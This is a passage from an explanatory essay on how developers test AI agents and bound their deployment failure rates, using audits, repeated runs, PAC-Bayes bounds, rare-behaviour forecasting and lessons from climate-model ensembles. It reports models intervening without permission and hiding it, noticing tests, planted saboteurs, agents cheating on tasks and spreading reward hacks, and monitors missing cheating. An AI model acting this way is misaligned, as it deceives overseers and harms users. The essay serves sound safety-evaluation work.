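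The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its rate of intervening without permission is roughly 76% to 99%, but only for this scenario. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models sometimes intervened openly but never hid an intervention in their 200 combined runs.

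Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody looked for a version in which it fails. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also generated text suggesting that the scenario might be a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Running a broad set of seeds doesn't produce a meaningful absolute rate either. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seeds with two auditors, giving 362 transcripts per model. It says that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could prompt each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Averages over the office assistant's conditions had the same weakness, because they changed when developers split one condition into several.

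Making the tests more realistic can also make their results harder to interpret. Rewriting the seeds and filtering out implausible auditor behaviour reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of about 47%. But some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked temptations that the new seeds had made less obvious. A lower failure rate could therefore mean that the test had missed the problem. Anthropic has since added an option to run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

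Researchers can test an audit by planting failures in models and checking whether the audit finds them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but the test included only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

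An audit finds individual scenarios in which a model fails, but not the whole region of failure. Developers could approximate that region by listing the features of a failing scenario and switching each one on and off. In the sabotage case, they might vary whether the model had objected, whether the lead had restricted its ability to post messages, and whether it could replace the file unnoticed. Six such features give 64 combinations, which would take 1,280 runs at 20 runs each. Developers could then use PRIM or a decision tree to find which combinations lead to sabotage. Lynch and colleagues examined some nearby versions of their scenarios but did not map them this way.

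### Retraining and testing again

Once a rule has proved accurate on new cases, developers can add environments from the failing region to the training distribution. Fahmy and colleagues retrained their networks on new simulated images that matched their rules, which raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. A rule with looser bounds is usually a better source of training cases than a tight one, because it covers more of the failures and also some cases where the policy already behaves well. Without those good cases, an office assistant might learn to refuse every long task.

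After developers retrain a model, its old failure cases are no longer good evidence of whether it is safe. Even if developers kept those exact cases out of training, they used them to decide what to add, so the model may have learned a narrow response to cases of that kind. This may have happened when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots. Developers therefore need new test cases from several sources.

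| Source of fresh cases | What new failures there would suggest |
|---|---|
| Inside the box | The retraining did not fix the problem |
| Just outside the box | The failing region is larger than the rule, or has moved |
| The rest of the environment space | The retraining made something else worse, or an earlier test missed a failure |

They also need to repeat the search from the start, because a directed search trained against the old policy may no longer find the new one's weaknesses. The four kinds of failure that Lynch and colleagues describe were discovered after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.

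All these cases belong to the development ensemble, because their results determine what developers do next. If developers later find a failure on the held-out ensemble and go back to fix it, that ensemble becomes part of development too, and they need a new one for the final test.

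## What a tested ensemble proves about deployment risk

After the final test on a held-out ensemble, developers want to know how often the policy will fail in deployment. They can use a result such as no failures in 1,000 environments to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit depends on how the test environments relate to those in deployment. The same result can support a limit of 0.3%, a limit of 3.5%, or no limit.

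### No failures in n tests

Suppose a policy fails in a share r of the environments it will meet in deployment, and developers test it in n environments drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that every test comes back clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million tasks at that limit |
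|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A policy with a failure rate above 0.3% would fail at least once in more than 95% of such 1,000-environment tests. So after a test with no failures, either the rate is at most 0.3%, or it is higher and the developers got an unlikely result. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If the policy fails in one of the 1,000 environments, the 0.3% limit rises to about 0.47%.

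In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. People driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, as they probably would, and researchers wanted to measure the rate to within 20%, they would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Any substantial change to the software during that time would also raise the question of whether the earlier miles still count.

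The rule assumes that developers notice every failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in records of AI agents' actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches a share s of failures, the limit after n clean tests becomes about 3/(n · s). With s = 80%, the limit after 1,000 clean tests is about 0.37%. The institute estimates how often its monitor misses cheating by testing it on cases that people had already identified. A monitor could do worse on cheating that people also find hard to spot, so s may be lower than such an estimate suggests.

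### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Language models often behave differently from one run to the next, so developers usually run each test scenario several times. If the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, a second run adds little to the first. Suppose developers run 25 scenarios five times each and see no failures. If all five runs of a scenario always agree, the developers have only 25 independent results, and the formula gives a limit of about 11%. Using n = 125 would give a limit of 2.4%, which is too low because it counts every run as independent.

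Statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size. For k scenarios with m runs each, it is

k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · c),

where c is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If c is 0.5, the 125 runs are worth about 42 independent ones, and the limit is about 7%. Developers can estimate c when some runs fail. When every run is clean, the data contain no information about it, so the cautious choice is c = 1.

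Repeated runs help catch intermittent failures. If a model fails in a scenario 20% of the time, a single run will miss the failure 80% of the time, but five runs will miss it only 33% of the time. However, repeated runs can't show how the model behaves in scenarios that nobody wrote.

The same reasoning applies to close relatives: 10,000 scenarios generated from one template may contain little more information than a single scenario.

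### What a table of cheating rates estimates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, based on each model's average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

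| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures estimate how often each model cheats in these 25 scenarios, with every scenario counting equally. A score of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

The table is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more inclined to cheat than GPT-6.2 Astra, at least in situations of this kind. Both faced the same scenarios, and a gap of 62 points is too large to come from a few unlucky runs. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The choice of scenarios matters too. Suppose an agent always cheats in 8% of the scenarios Gray Swan might have written and never in the rest.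 About 12% of random sets of 25 would include none of the scenarios where it cheats, and the agent would score zero on those sets.

The table doesn't estimate how often any of these agents would cheat at a particular company. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them at random from real work. If the company's tasks rarely offer a chance to cheat, the real rate would probably be lower. The tasks may also offer chances of a kind that none of the 25 scenarios contains. The confidence interval doesn't account for either possibility. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which means a customer can't compare them with its own tasks.

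Even a change in the prompt can greatly alter a measured cheating rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Models cheated in 33.0% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when told not to. A developer who quotes a cheating rate therefore also needs to give the prompt used to measure it.

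### Guarantees from the training environments

The 3/n rule requires developers to hold environments out of training, which is a drawback when environments are scarce. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let them train on every environment and still calculate a limit on the failure rate in new ones. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) adapted these bounds from image classification and similar problems to robots.

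Developers first choose a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, before they look at any training environments. They then draw N training environments independently from one distribution, which they don't need to know. Training produces a new distribution P over policies, and the robot picks its policy at random from P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

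C(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

C(P) is the average cost in new environments and C_train(P) is the average cost in the training environments. If a collision costs 1 and a safe run costs 0, both averages are collision rates. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P is from P₀. It penalises fitting the training environments too closely, because memorising them usually requires moving P far from P₀.

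With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.066 even if training changes nothing. If P₀ spreads its probability equally over 50 policies and training settles on one of them, KL is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 and the square root rises to about 0.080. So if a policy never collided in training, the formula guarantees only that its collision rate is at most 8%. Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula for their final figures.

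The researchers tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle that had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders using a distance sensor. They used training to choose among 50 steering rules, then estimated the true success rate using 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision-free rate | Actual rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
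| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The vehicle was about as safe with 100 training environments as with 10,000. The additional environments mostly let the researchers prove stronger claims about it.

For comparison, suppose the finished vehicle had collided in 8.8% of 1,000 fresh test environments. The ordinary statistical limit, at the same 99% confidence, would have guaranteed a collision-free rate of about 89%. This is slightly better than 87.9%, but it would have required another 1,000 environments. PAC-Bayes is most attractive when new environments are hard to obtain. Where a simulator can produce them easily, a held-out test is simpler and works for a policy of any size.

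A policy with more adjustable parts can move further from P₀, which can weaken the guarantee. When the researchers let training adjust ten numbers freely instead of choosing from 50 rules, the vehicle's success rate after training on 100 environments rose to 92.5%, but the guarantee fell to 77.6%. They also trained the last layers of a neural network to grasp objects with a robot arm. After training on 2,000 objects, the network had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty succeeded on about 78%, so the penalty may have improved the policy as well as the guarantee. These networks were small by the standards of 2026, and the results don't show that the method would give a useful guarantee for a large language model.

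The researchers also trained a small drone to avoid obstacles in 1,000 simulated environments. The bound guaranteed success in 88.6% of new ones. In a netted area with real obstacles, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This fits the guarantee but barely tests it, since 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The guarantee also didn't strictly cover the real flights, because it applied to environments drawn from the simulator and the theorem doesn't address how the real drone and its surroundings compare with simulated ones. The flights are useful mainly as a partial check on the simulator. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a computer used the positions of the drone and the obstacles to calculate what a sensor would have detected.

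Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, point out that such a guarantee no longer holds if a drone trained in one pattern of wind flies in another. They therefore calculate, for each manoeuvre, the region the drone could reach if gusts stay below a set strength, and count a flight as a success only if that entire region is clear of obstacles. The resulting guarantee is statistical for the placement of obstacles, but it holds for any wind within the limit because that part comes from the calculation rather than from sampling.

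### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A language model may answer millions of queries a day, while a test set often contains a few hundred or a few thousand. A test of 900 queries with no failures puts an upper limit of about 0.33% on the failure rate, which would still allow 300 failures in 90,000 queries. Developers would like to know whether the real number is closer to 300 or to zero.

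Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced 50 refusals in a row could still have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in a hundred. Even low probabilities matter across many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

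Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will rise as the number of queries grows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
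4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 90,000.

The researchers call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that often describes the largest values in big samples. It assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast exponent for the top query in 10,000 is then about 2.7, or a probability of 0.2%, and for the top query in 100,000 it is about 1.8, or 1.7%. Even the top query in a test of 1,000 would work only once in 10,000 attempts, yet the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries includes one that works about once in 60.

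To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used small samples as the test and large ones as the deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size, deployment size and model they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The average error of these worst-query forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of them must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

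These forecasts are better for deciding where to look than for certifying that a model is safe, because a tenfold difference can determine whether a product is acceptable. They also depend heavily on ten data points. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full responses and searched them for a keyword, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

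The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied a change in the number of queries but not in the kind of queries. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model, and that people may use it in new ways because of what it can do.

### When deployment differs from the test

The bounds so far all assume that deployment looks like the test, but developers under deep uncertainty can't assume this. A test ensemble chosen for variety deliberately contains too many rare conditions and too few common ones. Developers can still bound the risk if they are willing to set limits on two quantities. One is ε, the share of deployment that lies outside the tested conditions. The other is w, the largest factor by which any tested condition can be more common in the rest of deployment than in the test.

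Write f(θ) for the chance that the policy fails in environment θ, Q(θ) for how often θ appears in the test, and Λ′(θ) for how often it appears in the familiar part of deployment. Since Λ′(θ) is never more than w · Q(θ),

Σ Λ′(θ) · f(θ) ≤ w · Σ Q(θ) · f(θ) = w · r,

where r is the failure rate under the test's frequencies. In the unfamiliar part, there is no evidence, so the cautious assumption is that the policy always fails. Together these give

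deployment risk ≤ ε + (1 − ε) · w · r.

With 1,000 clean tests, r is at most 0.3%. If w is 5 and ε is 2%, the risk is at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 5 × 0.003 ≈ 3.5%. The unfamiliar 2% of deployment accounts for more than half of that bound.

| Clean tests | w | ε | Limit on deployment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2% | 2.1% |
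| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 7.9% |

Running ten times as many tests lowers the limit from 3.5% to 2.1%, but no number of tests of the same kind can bring it below 2%. After the first thousand or so tests, developers in this position would gain more by adding new kinds of conditions to the ensemble.

Developers have to justify the value of w by how the system will be used. If planted instructions appear in 10% of an office assistant's test tasks, and nobody believes they will appear in more than 50% of its real ones, w = 5 is enough for that condition. Developers have to make the same argument for every other condition and use the largest ratio. They also need to draw the test environments at random within the mix they chose, because a hand-picked example of each condition gives no basis for r.

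Basing the tests on records of real use is one way to keep w low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Internal traffic may differ from customer use, so w may not be 1 for the public product.

Researchers more often bound a shift by its KL divergence, much as distributionally robust optimisation limits the distance from a reference distribution. Matymov and colleagues prove that if the deployment mixture is within a divergence ρ of the training mixture, the average failure rate can rise by at most √(ρ/2). Majumdar and colleagues have a tighter bound, which they tested on the ground vehicle by enlarging the obstacles. The average obstacle radius grew by 11 centimetres, or 41% of the robot's own radius, and the divergence was about 0.08. With 5,000 training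 environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.0% without a shift and 80.3% with one. Matymov and colleagues' formula would have guaranteed about 73% under the shift. The actual success rate under the shift was about 92%, so most of the fall in the guarantee comes from allowing for worse shifts of the same size.

Divergence bounds are close to useless for rare failures. Under the simple formula, a divergence of 0.01 adds seven percentage points to the bound, far more than a failure rate of 0.3%. If even a tiny share of deployment has zero probability in the test, the divergence is infinite and there is no usable bound. Separating ε from w avoids both problems but requires justifying two numbers.

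Attackers can make any reasonable value of w too low. Suppose the policy fails in one condition that makes up 0.1% of the test distribution. A thousand random tests will miss it about 37% of the time. An attacker who finds it can use only that condition, which raises w to 1,000 for that attacker's tasks. Multiplying 0.3% by 1,000 gives 300%, which places no limit on the failure rate. For attacks, a directed search for failures is more informative than a random sample, although it doesn't produce a bound.

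Deploying a system differently can also push ε close to 100%. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and when that cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% of those who saw it cheated too. If agents didn't cheat in tests where they worked alone, we could therefore conclude almost nothing about how they would behave in a team with a shared record of work.

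Failures in such a team also cluster. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even a valid limit on the average failure rate would not limit how many agents fail at once, which may matter more for the harm they do.

### Estimating the unfamiliar share from logs

Developers who already have users can estimate ε from their logs. They sort the records into types, such as "edits a spreadsheet, can't undo, no planted instructions", and count the types that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

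ε ≈ (number of types seen once) / (number of records).

If 40 types each appear exactly once in 2,000 records, ε is about 2%. Each of those 40 records has a type that appears nowhere in the other 1,999, so 2% of records are new relative to the rest of the log. The next record should be new about as often.

The estimate of ε has its own sampling error. If another 20 types appear exactly twice, the standard error is roughly √(40 + 2 × 20)/2,000, or 0.45 percentage points, and the 95% upper limit for ε is about 2.7%. Using that figure raises the limit on deployment risk from 3.5% to 4.2%. Since the limits on r and ε each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence could be as low as 90%.

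The result is a valid ε only if the test ensemble covers every type in the log, including the 40 that appeared once. Otherwise, developers must add the share of records whose types they left out. If the ensemble omits types that account for 100 of the 2,000 records, ε is about 7% instead of 2%.

Developers also choose what counts as a type, and the answer depends on that choice. If every distinct wording is its own type, nearly every record is unique and ε is close to 100%. If there are only two types, tasks with tools and tasks without, ε is zero, but each type is so broad that a test sample may be very different from the real tasks in that type. w has to hold for the environments inside each type as well as for the types themselves. A coarse list therefore moves the uncertainty from ε, where developers can estimate it, to w, where they usually have to guess. A sensible check is to calculate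 ε at several levels of detail and report all the values.

Finally, the estimate describes the period in which the company collected the log. It works if next month's users resemble last month's. When the company gives its assistant access to email, or when a more capable model leads people to hand over longer tasks, types of use that no earlier log could have contained may make up a large share of the total within days. The old estimate of 2% would then be far too low, and the company could not tell this from the log.

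## When results from an ensemble support claims about conditions outside it

An upper bound on deployment risk that counts every unfamiliar environment as a failure is cautious, but often too high to be useful. Developers usually expect a policy that has behaved well in many varied environments to behave well in at least some untested ones. Climate scientists face a similar question when dozens of models produce similar projections that nobody can check yet. Philosophers have argued for years over whether such agreement is evidence for the projections.

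### When climate models agree

Suppose that in each of two dozen climate models, the same level of emissions makes the 2090s more than 2°C warmer than the 1890s. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined three arguments for giving such agreement special weight. She considered only claims that scientists don't already regard as very likely or very unlikely. Her conclusions therefore don't cast doubt on the expectation that the climate will keep warming, which also rests on basic physics, observations and simpler models.

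The most ambitious argument is that a claim is probably true if all the models in the ensemble agree on it. This follows if at least one model is right, since the others give the same answer. But research groups build the models that their expertise and budgets allow rather than sampling from the full range of plausible models, so the models may all be wrong. Good performance on past climate doesn't rule this out, because the record is short and modellers have partly tuned their models to it.

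A weaker argument is that agreement should at least raise scientists' confidence. By Bayes' rule, agreement E raises the probability of a claim H only if

P(E | H) > P(E | not H).

If the models share a serious error, they might be about as likely to agree on a hypothesis H when it is false as when it is true. Parker concluded that scientists could not rule this out for the claims that interested them.

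The last argument is about security, meaning how well the evidence would hold up if an assumption behind it were false. Two thermometers of different designs make a temperature reading more secure, because a fault in one need not affect the other. Climate models share many assumptions, so a single false one could undermine all their results.

### Dethier's reply

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier accepts that agreement among models rarely helps with the questions climate researchers now study, but he attributes this to the questions rather than the models. His example is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Agreement can help answer whether it lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, because the two possible answers exclude each other.

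The evidence from n models favours a claim over its negation by a factor of

s · r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ,

where rᵢ is how many times likelier model i is to support the claim if it is true than if it is false. The factor s adjusts for errors that the models share, and is below 1 when such errors explain the agreement better than the truth of the claim does. Dethier imagines ten weak models, each with r = 1.5, and sets s at 0.2. The total is 0.2 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 11.5, which would take someone from 50% confidence in the claim to 92%.

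However, researchers can't use agreement among models to choose between overlapping ranges. If every model's estimate lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every estimate also lies between 1 and 5°C, so the models agree on both ranges. To decide which range to report, researchers have to look at how the estimates are distributed.

Dethier calls his numbers arbitrary but, if anything, too pessimistic. The penalty of 0.2 has the same effect as counting the ten models as six independent ones. If they counted as only two, the factor would be 1.5² = 2.25 and confidence would reach only 69%. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, cites estimates that the models in a large comparison may be equivalent to only a dozen or so independent ones. A dozen would still be more than enough for Dethier's argument if each model were better than chance.

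It is harder to establish whether the models are more reliable than chance. Dethier argues that scientists vet them so thoroughly that they would probably have noticed a model whose yes-or-no answers were usually wrong. Parker replies that reliability varies with the question. If the true change in a region's rainfall is close to the threshold for a "significant" change, a small error shared by most of the models could make most of them give the wrong answer. The two positions are closer than they first appear, since Parker regards the models' reliability on many such questions as unknown, and Dethier claims at minimum that a reasonable person may assume they are reliable.

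### Why the spread can be too narrow

Let each model's estimate be

xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ,

where T is the true value, b is an error common to all the models, and eᵢ is the model's own error. The differences between models reveal only the eᵢ. With 25 models whose own errors have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the average of the estimates has a standard error of 0.1°C. If b is 0.8°C, the average will still be wrong by about 0.8°C, and adding more models of the same kind won't help.

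The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes a rough allowance for this. According to Parker, it usually fits a bell curve to the models' projections and takes the middle 90%. It then describes that range as only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. For one moderately high emissions scenario, this method gave 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The size of the allowance is a matter of judgement, and Parker notes that critics could ask why the IPCC lowers the probability by one category instead of two.

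A narrow spread can be a sign that a prediction is accurate. Dethier cites evidence that when climate models get a prediction wrong, they tend to err in different ways, so a wide spread often accompanies a large error. But researchers can establish this only for predictions they can check.

Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends the view that possibilities represent uncertainty about climate better than probabilities do. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that the case for this view is weak. Developers don't need to settle this dispute to look for weaknesses, since one failure in a plausible environment shows that a policy needs work. They do need probabilities to claim that failures will be rare.

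### Many environments from one generator

Freiesleben and Grote point out that climate scientists compare many models of one planet, whereas machine-learning researchers usually test one model across many sets of conditions. In AI testing, each environment stands in for real use, so the shared errors are any features the environments have in common that real use lacks.

CoinRun shows that a large ensemble can add little evidence. Dethier's formula multiplies together a factor r for each success. Here, r is how much likelier a success is if the agent seeks the coin than if it merely runs right. In the original levels, both kinds of agent would succeed about equally often, so r is about 1. If r is exactly 1, even 100,000 successes would not favor one explanation over the other.

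Levels with a moved coin are much more informative. Of the two hypothetical policies, the coin-seeking one gets a moved coin in 90% of levels and the other in 59%. One success therefore favours the coin-seeking policy by a factor of 0.90/0.59 ≈ 1.5, and ten independent successes favour it by a factor of about 68. Ten such levels can provide more evidence about which policy was learned than any number of levels where both policies are equally likely to succeed.

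A feature shared by every environment in an ensemble is often harder to notice than the position of a coin. If one language model writes all the test tasks for an office assistant, every simulated user may write in complete sentences, and every file may have a name that describes its contents. The assistant may have learned to check only a file's name before deleting it, which would be unreliable in a folder where files have uninformative names like "final2".

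Developers can borrow a remedy from climate science. Each generation of climate models corrects some flaws of the last, and Parker explains that similar projections from both generations are evidence that those flaws had little effect on the projections. Developers could likewise give the simulated files bad names, or have people write some of the tasks, and rerun the test. Similar results would rule out dependence on the feature they changed, but the results could still depend on features that nobody suspected.

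### Assumptions that reach beyond the ensemble

Any claim about untested environments requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones. Four such assumptions are especially useful, and developers can partly test each.

| Assumption | What it would let developers claim | How to test it | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions recombine tested factors | New combinations are safe | Hold out some combinations | The Inland Empire water plan was vulnerable only when three conditions coincided |
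| Risk changes smoothly | Environments close to tested ones are about as safe | Test between and just beyond the tested values | The shield-collecting agent did well in short episodes and badly in long ones |
| Risk rises steadily with difficulty | Anything easier than a tested environment is at least as safe | Look for reversals | Four models cheated more under a prompt that forbade cheating |
| The policy relies on a cause that stays fixed | Other features can change without harm | Change the cause alone, then everything else | CoinRun agents relied on direction, not the coin |

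Results for separate factors can support a claim about their combination if the factors act independently. Suppose an office assistant fails in 2% of long tasks and 3% of tasks with planted instructions. If the two problems are independent, it should fail in about 5% of long tasks with planted instructions. Developers can test this by keeping that combination out of training and then measuring the failure rate on it. A rate near 5% would support the assumption for this pair, while a rate of 20% would show that the factors interact. Even many successful checks give no evidence about a factor that was missing from every environment, such as a second assistant working in the same folder.

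*Smoothness.* In symbols, the assumption is that

|f(θ) − f(θ′)| ≤ L · d(θ, θ′),

where f is the chance of failure, d is the distance between two environments and L limits how fast the risk can change. If the assistant fails in 1% of 40-step tasks, and each extra step adds at most 0.1 percentage points, it fails in at most 3% of 60-step tasks. But developers have to estimate L from the environments they tested, and may miss a sudden change outside them.

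The assumption is particularly doubtful for language models, because nobody has a reliable measure of distance between prompts. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code seemed almost perfectly aligned until the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, a change that a person would consider trivial.

If risk rises steadily as environments get harder, a good result on the hardest environment tested also covers all the easier ones. Physics can give a reason for this assumption, because a faster car, for example, needs more room to stop. But the assumption doesn't support claims that a system is safe in environments harder than the hardest one tested.

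In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, Lloyd (2015) makes the climate version of this argument. Her example includes 14 models that reproduced 20th-century warming in 58 simulations. The models differ in many details but share a "causal core", the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. Lloyd argues that the models' agreement supports this core because separate observations and experiments support both the core and the models' other assumptions. Her argument is mainly about what caused past warming, so it doesn't directly contradict Parker's doubts about forecasts.

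For a trained policy, the equivalent of the core is the feature that produces the good behaviour. Developers can look for it by varying parts of the environment separately. A coin-seeking agent should change its route when only the coin moves, and it should still reach the coin when the terrain, colours and monsters change but the coin stays in place. Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, could provide separate evidence that the policy represents and uses the coin's position.

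The feature also has to keep its meaning in deployment. An assistant that deletes files only after the user approves is safe as long as the approvals are genuine. If attackers learn to forge them, the assistant can follow the same rule and still cause harm.

### Leaving out whole families

A more demanding test leaves an entire family of conditions out of training. Developers divide the environments into families, such as email tasks and spreadsheet tasks. They train a policy on all but one family, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each family has been left out once. The table gives an invented example for the office assistant.

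| Family | Unsafe actions when the family was in training | Unsafe actions when it was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 1% | 1% |
| Calendars | 1% | 2% |
| Web research | 1% | 2% |
| Email | 1% | 15% |

A developer who mixed the families and held out random tasks would see a failure rate of 1%. The last column better indicates what might happen when the company connects the assistant to something new. Its average is 5%, but the email result matters more, because the next tool could resemble email. Developers can also investigate why the email result differs. Perhaps email is the only family in which an action immediately affects someone other than the user.

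The number of families limits what the test can show, however many tasks each one contains. If a training method had no trouble with any of ten left-out families, the 95% upper limit on the share of new families where it would have trouble is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Even this assumes that new families resemble random draws from the same source as the first ten. A family that only a more capable model makes possible wouldn't meet that condition.

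The test also evaluates the training method rather than the finished policy, which developers would normally train on every family. Each family left out requires another training run, which may cost too much for a large model. Developers can instead leave a family out of safety training alone, as OpenAI did when it trained a model on beneficial traits without any health or science conversations. This costs less, but the model's earlier training will already have included a great deal of text about health.

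### A limit on every training method

Better training methods can't remove the need for assumptions. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved impossibility theorems for *domain adaptation*, in which a system learns in one set of conditions and has to work in another. They gave the learner training examples with the right answers and deployment examples without them, and considered three assumptions.

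1. The inputs in training and deployment are similar.
2. Some rule that the learner could adopt works well in both.
3. The right answer to any given input is the same in both.

They proved that without the first or the second assumption, the remaining two aren't enough to guarantee success for any method.

A simple case shows why similarity matters. Suppose an assistant learns to tidy users' private folders, and its developers have a list of the shared folders it will handle in deployment. In one possible world, everyone wants old files deleted from shared folders, while in another, deleting them destroys colleagues' work. The training data and the list are identical in both worlds, so any training method produces the same assistant, which is wrong in at least one of them. The second and third assumptions hold here, because each world has fixed right answers and a rule that works for both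 private and shared folders.

Ben-David and colleagues also examined a common remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. They found pairs of problems that look the same to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves performance on one and seriously worsens it on the other.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that training usually fails in new conditions. But they show that a claim about such conditions depends on information missing from the training examples and unlabelled inputs. In the folder example, one person who knows what colleagues want could provide that information.

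### Methods designed for new conditions

Researchers in *domain generalisation* train systems on several kinds of data and want them to work on a kind they have never seen. A typical experiment is a leave-one-family-out test, in which researchers train a system on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then test it on sketches. By 2020 many papers had reported methods that beat ordinary training.

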